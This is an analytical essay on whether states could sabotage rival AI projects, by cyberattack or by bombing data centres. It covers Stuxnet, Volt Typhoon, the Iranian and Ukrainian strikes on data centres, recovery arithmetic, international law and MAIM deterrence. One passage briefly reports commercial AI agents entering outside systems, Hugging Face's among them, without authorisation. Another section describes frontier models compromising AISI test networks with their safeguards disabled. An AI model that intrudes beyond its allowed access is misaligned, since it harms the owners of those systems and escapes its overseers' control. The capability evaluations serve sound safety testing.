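The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. It based this on international inspectors' reports, which showed Iran removing and replacing an unusually large number of machines. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, so the number Stuxnet destroyed is uncertain.

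Estimates of the delay differ even more. American officials told the New York Times that the wider sabotage programme had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed Iran's build-up of low-enriched uranium. In a 2013 RUSI Journal article, Ivanka Barzashka judged the evidence of damage inconclusive and suggested that the attack may even have benefited Iran overall. The officials had better information than the outsiders, but they also had a reason to claim success. Since Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing, two years looks like an upper limit.

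In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. The program had spread far beyond Natanz. By that September the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. Stuxnet did little harm elsewhere because its creators had written it to attack only equipment set up like that at Natanz.

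Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and had about 19,000 by late 2013. It also built up its own hacking forces. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks' websites. Iran had other grievances by then, including sanctions, so these attacks may not have been a response to Stuxnet alone.

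### What carries over to AI

Stuxnet infected the control systems at Natanz, probably through a USB drive, even though they had no internet connection. An isolated AI cluster would have the same weakness, since people must still bring in software, data and replacement parts.

In other ways an AI project is harder to hold back than Iran's enrichment programme. Iran had to build a new centrifuge for each one it lost, but a developer can reload its weights. Natanz was also a single plant with a fairly stable design, which gave the attackers years to study it. AI developers change their software constantly and use many data centres. Several American companies are close to the frontier, so disabling one would leave the others. As more compute goes to post-training, the work may also spread over many smaller runs, so that ruining one would do less damage.

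Delays matter more in AI, however. An 18-month delay was modest for a nuclear programme that had already lasted decades, but it would be three times the current gap between American and Chinese models. A state that believed its rival was about to build AGI might be tempted to sabotage it even for a two-month delay.

Few cyberattacks have achieved anything on that scale. Sulmeyer argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that their effects have almost always been tactical. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, to work within complex rules on secrecy, and to assemble enough experts. He expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts.

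### Whether sabotage would stay below the threshold of war

Hendrycks and colleagues expect covert sabotage to cause little diplomatic fallout. Such sabotage need not kill anyone, the victim can usually repair the damage, and a government that wants to avoid a fight can keep quiet about it. Stuxnet, for example, did not start a war. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with similar effects.

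This evidence comes from cases with lower stakes. Iran was far weaker than the countries it suspected, and people answering a survey do not have to decide whether their country is about to lose its future security. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In the earlier formula, sabotage with a downside of 0.05 is worthwhile if q × s is above about 36 percent. If it also has a one-in-ten chance of starting a war with a downside of 1, the expected downside rises to 0.15 and the threshold to 50 percent. Sabotage that only delays a rival would often fall below that threshold.

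Deniability can lead the victim to blame the wrong country, even though it is supposed to keep the risk low. Attackers can hide behind other people's computers, and Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to imitate other countries' coding styles. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) provides another reason for doubt, because a sophisticated attack is weaker evidence of a state's involvement if amateurs can carry one out. An intrusion also may not reflect any state's intent. According to CSIS, commercial AI agents entered outside systems without authorisation in 2026, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

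Identifying the attacker can take longer than a crisis allows. In November 2026 an AI-assisted attack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. On the fifth day many of its online benefit services were still down and the government had not said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. In a two-country race, the victim would probably suspect its rival whatever the evidence, and might even suspect sabotage after an ordinary hardware failure. Harris and Harris therefore want data centres secure enough that an attacker cannot damage them without leaving evidence of who did it.

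Sabotage can also spread beyond its target. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it crippled companies around the world. American officials put the damage at more than $10 billion. Chinese and American developers use much of the same software and many of the same Nvidia chips, so a careless attack could damage the attacker's own industry.

Finally, an attack can use up the access that made it possible. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown flaws in Windows, which Microsoft fixed after the program was discovered. An agency that sabotages an AI project may also lose its ability to monitor the project, and so be unable to tell whether the sabotage worked.

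### Volt Typhoon

Before an attack begins, spying and preparing for sabotage look much the same. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has been hacking into American infrastructure since at least mid-2021, is the clearest example. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) lists communications, utilities, transport and government among the group's targets, on the US mainland and the Pacific island of Guam. In May 2023 Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

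Christopher Wray, then FBI director, linked the group to "the defining threat of our generation". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in 2024 that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. China denies the accusations. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that officials say the targets are useful for gathering intelligence, but that the same access could let China shut off power or close ports and slow an American military response.

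The campaign continued after its public exposure. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes how the group routed its most sensitive intrusions through chains of other people's routers and business equipment. In the early chains, it used a device for a single session and then restored it to its original state. In several cases it erased or altered the victims' logs. DiMolfetta's *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026) cites sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

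Most of this access seems to be meant for a war over Taiwan rather than a race to AGI. But AI data centres also need power, water and communications, so China could use some of this access against them. Even a short disruption could cause alarm. In July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise in which members of Congress played the United States and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. CSIS warns that in such a crisis American leaders might not know whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking.

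A spy inside an AI company would create the same confusion. The spy's agency might only want to know how close its rival was to AGI, and it might be reassured by what it learned. But the company's government would see an intruder who could also sabotage the next training run.

### AI systems as attackers

AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A newer version completed it in six of ten attempts, according to CyberScoop. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts.

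On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder test. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not plant any route into it. OpenAI's two Astra models took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

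These results do not show that a model could sabotage a frontier AI project. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which a state could do itself only if it had the weights. A mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection, but some of its defences were off and it had no security team to respond. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. After taking over a network, a saboteur would still have to damage the training without the developer noticing or recovering quickly.

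For now, the models probably help attackers more against organisations that are slow to fix their systems. An intruder needs to find only one way in, and can repeat a run costing a few hundred dollars against many targets. A well-run AI company has better prospects, because it can test its own network with full access and fix what it finds. In a two-week trial, AISI used frontier models to search a test version of its research platform, and found and fixed several real weaknesses.

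The United States currently has an advantage in both attack and defence because its companies have the strongest models. That advantage may be brief, because open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests in 2025, and the gap was smaller in a later round of tests.

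## Physical attack on data centres

A state that cannot steal its rival's AI model or break into its networks could still bomb the data centres that run the model. A company cannot move a data centre out of range, though it can reduce the risk of theft and hacking by fixing software flaws, dismissing spies and disconnecting training clusters from the internet.

### Why analysts discuss bombing

The largest AI data centres are few and easy to find. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College describe American campuses of 7, 9 and 11 gigawatts that are planned or under way. The 11-gigawatt campus would use about as much power as all the world's AI chips did in January 2026. Even a cluster of 100,000 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, and its power lines, substations and cooling equipment are visible in satellite photographs.

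Companies build on this scale because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, which is faster over short distances. Spreading the chips out would make them harder to bomb but also make training slower and more expensive.

A data centre also depends on local supplies of power and water, which an attacker could hit instead of the building. Vogt and Kollars add that a single strike hurts every organisation that relies on the site. Lost chips and transformers may take months or years to replace.

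The best-known early proposal to bomb data centres was meant to enforce an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, not to beat China. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, called for the ban in Time magazine in March 2023. Governments would track every AI chip sold, and the ban would bind their own armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the signatories should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

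Yudkowsky's argument for using airstrikes to enforce a universal ban does not justify bombing a competitor for winning a race. Under the ban, a country could avoid attack by obeying the same rule as everyone else, but a country attacked for winning could avoid it only by giving up its lead while the attacker kept its own data centres running. Many people would reject both kinds of strike.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, later warned that the idea had reached military thinkers. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he described "whispers in war colleges and military journals" about using strikes to solve the problem of AGI, and said Silicon Valley was shouting for them. He called such talk irresponsible and wanted the United States to seek an AGI treaty with China, but also to prepare to defend itself against commando raids and hypersonic missiles. He named no college or journal,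 so his warning does not show how common the idea was. By August 2026, when CNAS published Stokes's report, analysts were openly discussing such strikes.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated across the Gulf. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), soon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to put out fires caused further damage.

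AWS designs its network so that if one site fails, others nearby can usually take over its work. Each region has at least three availability zones, or groups of data centres, and the zones are a meaningful distance apart but within 100 kilometres of one another. In the Emirates, however, the drones badly impaired two of the three zones at once, according to *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026). Banks and payment companies lost services, though Chan reported that the disruption was local and limited, unlike the worldwide outages that AWS software faults have caused.

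The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the Bahrain disruption was the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre. Other data centres had been attacked before. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its invasion, by which time Ukraine was moving its records to servers abroad.

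Iran then widened its threats. In late March its Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology giants and the Emirati AI company G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In April a second availability zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole cloud region offline. In July, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran claimed to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, but no independent source confirmed this. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and investors that gave money, land or energy to AI companies he accused of aiding attacks.

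On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the system could withstand, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

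A small number of drones therefore did more lasting damage than AWS's early updates suggested. The continuing war may explain some of the delay, since a company has little reason to install expensive equipment where another missile may land. A government determined to restore its AI project might rebuild faster. But an AI developer could also have more trouble than AWS's customers did in moving its work elsewhere, because few places have tens of thousands of advanced chips to spare.

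The strikes have not driven AI investors out of the Gulf. EnterpriseAM reports that construction of major projects worth more than $100 billion has generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs. The Emirates may spread out a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and officials have hinted at building underground. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that OpenAI had expected to take a fifth of that campus but had signed no lease by September.

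Iran's strikes in the Gulf are a poor model for an attack on an AI campus deep inside China or the United States. Iran hit ordinary cloud facilities in small, nearby countries without nuclear weapons. The United States was already attacking Iran, so the strikes did not start a war between them. Iran also wanted to punish American companies and their host countries, whereas a state trying to stop AGI would have to do enough damage to change the outcome of a race. Vogt and Kollars think that keeping data centres inside the United States or China protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

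### The Ukrainian strikes on Russian AI

A closer comparison is Ukraine's October 2026 attacks on data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed state. Drones struck three sites of the technology company Yandex on 8, 9 and 11 October and one site of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 14 October. A fifth attack, on 18 October, hit a site in St Petersburg that serves a social network, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026). Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's leading AI developers. Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train its models, were all at sites the drones hit, according to CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions*.

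Nobody outside the companies knows how much the strikes set back Russian AI. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) puts the delay at years. It relies on an investigation by T-invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, which found that soot had got into the servers, that cleaning them could take up to half a year, and that replacing the Nvidia chips under sanctions would take years. As a Ukrainian outlet, UA.News has a reason to exaggerate the damage. Yandex, which has a reason to hide it, has not said whether the supercomputers were damaged. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* adds that the first attack may have been aimed at a neighbouring factory that supplies the defence industry.

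The effect on ordinary services was easier to see. The 11 October strike in Vladimir disrupted more than 80 of them, including banking apps and ride-hailing, and cut power to parts of the city. Yandex restored most of its critical cloud services within days by moving them to other data centres. A stock analyst quoted in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) pointed out that this option disappears if the attacks continue. Sberbank said its systems kept working normally.

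Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The two countries had already been at war for more than four years, and Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, called the strikes a "tit-for-tat response" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Russia also had no AI lead to lose. Sberbank estimates that it and Yandex trail the global leaders by up to nine months, but the gap is probably larger, since the supercomputers in question use a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020. The attacks show that nuclear weapons don't automatically protect a country's data centres, but they are weak evidence of how China or the United States would react to a first strike in peacetime.

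### How much time a strike buys

The delay depends on how much compute the attacker destroys and how quickly the owner replaces it. Suppose the attacker destroys a fraction f of a country's AI chips, and the surviving stock then grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the stock will be (1 − f) × gᵗ times its old size, so it gets back to where it was when gᵗ = 1/(1 − f). The delay in years is

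t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g).

If g = 2.5, which is broadly in line with recent growth, losing half its chips sets a state back 0.69/0.92 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. Losing nine tenths sets it back about two and a half years. Each further halving of the stock adds nine months, so going from 90 to 95 percent destroyed causes as much delay as destroying the first half did.

The formula assumes that the owner can add new chips only in proportion to the chips it has left. That might be roughly true if it paid for new chips with the income from old ones, or if an attack frightened investors away. But the factories would still be making chips, and the owner would already have ordered many of them. A stock that was due to grow from 1 to 2.5 over the next year would gain 1.5 in new chips. If these still arrived at an even rate, the owner could replace the loss of half its original stock in 0.5/1.5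 of a year, or four months.

The delay then keeps shrinking. Without any loss, a project that needed 2.5 times the old stock would have had enough chips after a year. If the country lost half its chips, the project would then be short by half the old stock, but new chips would be arriving at 3.75 times the old stock a year, so the shortfall would last less than two months. The table compares these cases.

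| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if growth depends on surviving chips | Time to regain the old stock if new chips keep arriving | Extra wait for a project needing 2.5 times the old stock, if new chips keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 4 months | 1.6 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 7 months | 2.9 months |

These figures hold only if the owner has somewhere to put the new chips. If the attack also destroyed the power supply and the buildings, the chips might sit unused for months. The Gulf strikes suggest that rebuilding the site could take longer than replacing the chips.

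China is about six months behind the United States in AI, so a strike that delayed American AI by two months would not let it catch up. The United States as a whole has five times as much compute as China, and would still have two and a half times as much after losing half its chips. The effects of an American strike on China would probably last longer, because China has trouble both making advanced chips and buying them. If its surviving stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, China would take about 20 months to recover from losing half its chips.

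A published paper on whether the United States or China can deny AI to the other uses a computer model of strikes on both countries' compute that accounts for more of these complications.

It includes progress in software, attacks on chip plants and the defender's response. Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of current compute made little difference, for the reason the table shows. Destroying chip plants caused a maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack came before the defender had installed most of the chips it would need. The most effective campaign attacked both existing compute and chip plants, then kept destroying 90 percent of new compute every month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

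In the model, the defender's government can also seize the surviving chips and give nine tenths of them to the leading AI company. Suppose that company had a quarter of the country's chips before the attack. If the attacker destroyed half of all the chips, the company would end up with 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent of the original stock, nearly twice what it had before. The attacker would have to destroy more than 72 percent to leave the company worse off. In practice, chips scattered across many sites are less useful for one large training run, so this calculation overstates how well the company would do.

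The results depend heavily on forecasts of how fast AI will improve, and especially on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. The model also assumes that the defender will pay whatever it takes to rebuild on schedule. If investors and insurers withdrew, the delay would be longer. The conclusion that bombing delays a rival by a few years at most seems sound if the defender is determined to rebuild, but a government might decide that rebuilding was not worth the risk of another attack.

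### Dispersal, chip plants and air defence

An owner that feared attack could spread its chips over more sites. Running a finished model and much of post-training are easy to divide among sites. Pre-training is harder to divide, but Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. If a country had 30 sites of equal size and an attacker had an 80 percent chance of destroying each one it struck, the attacker would have to strike all 30 to destroy 80 percent of the compute on average. It would miss any site it did not know about.

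Data centres abroad complicate the attacker's plans further. Chinese and American companies use data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and bombing one of them would be an attack on Malaysia. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China doing this, but think it might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access. Foreign sites can also be the easiest to hit, as Amazon found in the Gulf, so they are better used as a reserve than as an AI project's main site.

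Chip plants are a more tempting target because there are so few. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a new plant takes years to build. China could cut off the American supply by attacking or blockading Taiwan, but it would also lose the Nvidia chips it buys or smuggles. The United States could bomb China's chip plants, and Western export controls would make it hard for China to replace the machines. Either attack would be most effective early on, when the evidence that AGI was coming would be weakest and a president would find it hardest to justify a war.

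Air defences can reduce the damage but rarely stop every weapon. On the night of the Vladimir strike, Russia claimed to have shot down 479 drones, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. If a defence stops 95 percent of drones and an attacker sends 50 at one site, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. But one small drone may do little harm to a large campus. China and the United States also share no land border, so neither could launch thousands of drones at the other as Ukraine can at Russia. They would need bombers, long-range missiles or agents on the ground, all of which are scarcer or easier to stop.

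### Strikes on nuclear programmes

States have bombed their rivals' nuclear facilities several times, with mixed results. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 article in International Security that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had to use a slower technical route, but a decade later it was close to being able to build a bomb. Its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

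Israel had more lasting success in Syria. In September 2007 it bombed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, that American intelligence identified as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared the site and did not rebuild. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. An attacker could hardly stay silent after bombing a data centre that millions of people use.

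Iran's programme was larger and more spread out. Israel attacked it for twelve days in June 2025, and American bombers also hit the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. According to a leaked early intelligence assessment, they had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. After the strikes, international inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Eight months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

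The United States once considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options ranging from sabotage to air strikes, and President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting against China. In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. He also thought that a strike would only delay the programme, and that the Americans might not know where all the important plants were.

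In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a different plant, so bombing the plutonium reactor would not have stopped the test. China later became a nuclear power that the United States could deter, as Robert Johnson had expected. People who think AGI would give a decisive advantage would say the comparison fails here, because no later deterrent could make up for losing the race.

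An AI project is more like Iran's nuclear programme than like Osirak or al-Kibar. It occupies many sites, and its staff would keep their knowledge after an attack. A company can also send its most valuable product, the model weights, to another country over a network, which is easier than moving uranium by truck, as Iran may have had to do. Osirak suggests that an attack could turn a commercial AI industry into a secret government project with more money and stronger reasons to build AGI. Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, unlike the United States and China.

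### The law on starting an attack

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but China and the United States can each veto this. A state can also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but building AGI is not an armed attack.

Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may use force to stop an imminent attack. The classic test comes from the Caroline affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told the British they had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A state that bombed a data centre because of what its owner might do in a year would fail this test.

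Some lawyers prefer a looser standard, under which a state may act in its last window of opportunity to stop an attack. A government might argue that once its rival had AGI, it would be too late to defend itself. But it would still need evidence that the rival intended to attack, not only that it would soon be able to. Israel made a similar argument for bombing the Osirak reactor, claiming that Iraq would use it to make bombs to destroy Israel. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The case for bombing an AI project to prevent a shift in power is weaker than Israel's was, so such a strike would almost certainly be illegal. It could be legal if the rival was already using the system to prepare an imminent attack.

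### The law on data centres as targets

Once a war has begun, a separate body of law limits what each side may attack, whoever started it. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic definition and reads it more broadly to include some economic targets that sustain a war.

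A data centre used to plan air strikes or process intelligence could therefore be a lawful target, even if a private company owns it. Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The American military increasingly relies on commercial computing, and *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) argues that mixing military and commercial work in one building has become a liability. David Deptula, a retired American general, calls data a "strategic asset" and wants the United States to treat data centres as a national security priority (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). An enemy's lawyers could cite such statements to justify an attack.

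Attacking a data centre that is only training a commercial model is much harder to justify legally. The law considers an object's intended future use, so an attacker could claim that the finished model would go to the army. But almost any advanced model could help an army somehow, and if that were enough, most of the technology industry would become a lawful target. Iran's list is also too broad, because a company's nationality or its contracts elsewhere do not make every building it owns a military objective.

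Even when a data centre is a lawful target, the attacker must take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers generally count deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property as harm, but they disagree about how far to count indirect effects, such as a hospital losing its records or a city losing its electricity. These effects could easily be the worst result of bombing a data centre. The protocol also restricts attacks near nuclear power plants if the attacks could release radiation that would cause severe losses among civilians. Sberbank's data centre at Balakovo, for example, is close to the nuclear plant that powers it.

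A government that believed its survival was at stake might ignore international law. The law could still affect whether an attack was practical, because the United States would probably want to use bases in Japan or other allied countries to strike China. Those allies would have to decide whether to help start a war that most of the world would consider illegal and that could lead China to fire missiles at their territory.

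## Whether the threat of sabotage can deter a race

A state that can damage its rival's AI project can also threaten to do so, hoping the rival will hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, builds a strategy on this idea. It was written by three Americans: Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and expect to survive it.

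### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it was complete, and a government that expected this would have less reason to race.

Hendrycks and colleagues were partly arguing against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They thought rivals would sabotage it, since its data centres would be easy to find and many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries.

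MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The paper claimed that states were already approaching this kind of standoff. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version for general readers in TIME, predicted that MAIM would "become the default regime" as governments recognised the danger. MAIM's proponents advised governments to prepare for the standoff and make it more stable, because an unplanned one could easily end in war.

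The threats escalate in steps. First, states spy on each other's AI projects. If a project looks dangerous, they covertly sabotage its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then destroy data centres. Finally, they threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival can back down at any step. IAPS adds more extreme steps, such as assassinating leading researchers and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck electronics across the continent. It thinks China would be far less likely to take these steps than to launch a cyberattack.

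Hendrycks and colleagues want each state to explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that the other does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to open them to some form of inspection. For example, an AI system might examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

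This last piece of advice conflicts with the need to prevent theft. IAPS points out that people who want MAIM to work might prefer AI companies to stay below SL5, RAND's highest security level, so that a rival could use hackers instead of missiles. Hendrycks argues that companies should focus on keeping out terrorists and disloyal insiders, which requires SL3 or SL4, because SL5 is much harder to reach and less important.

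### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens to destroy | The attacker's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project, and other targets if that fails |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival has the capability it fears |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack, which is hard to miss | A judgement about how far a research project has got |
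| Whether the response survives a first blow | Yes, if submarines or other hidden forces survive | Perhaps not, if the rival already has superintelligence |
| What must stay exposed | Cities | Data centres |

The most important difference between MAIM and MAD is timing. A president with missile submarines at sea can wait to find out whether an attack is real, because the submarines will still be able to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state that waits could lose its chance to strike. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a rival which reached superintelligence first could prevent the strike. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because it relies on first strikes for enforcement, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

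Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid. They say MAIM does not depend on retaliation or require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government whoever is behind it. This is a good answer to Wildeford and Delaney's objection that MAIM lacks the assured retaliation that makes MAD work, but it does not address Mazarr's complaint that MAIM rewards whoever strikes early.

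Identifying the attacker also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. Sabotage low on the escalation ladder is meant as a warning. If the victim blames a faulty chip, it has received no warning, and if it blames a third country, it may retaliate against that country instead.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a better comparison. The example is discouraging because, although Stuxnet and the bombing of 2025 may have delayed an Iranian bomb, the threat of such attacks did not persuade Iran to give up enriching uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike China or the United States.

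MAIM has one precedent in nuclear deterrence for leaving valuable targets exposed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences and so kept each country's cities vulnerable to the other's missiles. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. A similar agreement on data centres would be harder to keep, because their owners also want to protect them from criminals, accidents and other governments.

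### Detecting that a rival is close

MAIM requires each state to notice when the other is close to superintelligence. Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to see from space, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the heat from so many chips makes it hard to put one underground. An analyst can use a site's power supply to estimate how many chips the site could hold. This gives an upper limit on what the owner could do there, but little evidence of how the owner is using the site.

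Chip sales provide another estimate, though smuggling makes the Chinese total very uncertain. They can also mislead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service.

Better algorithms are much harder to spot from outside. If a new method makes training four times as efficient, a cluster of 100,000 chips can do the work of 400,000 but looks the same in a satellite photograph. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to train than leading American models. According to AI Frontiers, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that intelligence agencies track new algorithms, model designs and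 ways of learning from less data, as well as chips, data centres, energy and talent.

Public releases come too late to fill this gap, because a company with a model that could automate AI research would have a strong reason to use it privately before selling it. A rival that waited for the release could lose most of the time it had to act.

It is also hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing, because automated AI research would consist largely of running existing models and so would look much like serving customers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, describe AI as being in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often work in the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn the other country's military and economic secrets.

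Spies can learn things that satellites cannot show, such as the results of experiments and senior researchers' plans. According to AI Frontiers, such spying is easier for China, because security at American companies is lax and an open society is easier to infiltrate. But Chinese spies would have to watch at least a dozen American developers, some with several sites. American spies would have to infiltrate companies with close ties to the Chinese government, in a state that can monitor its citizens with few restrictions.

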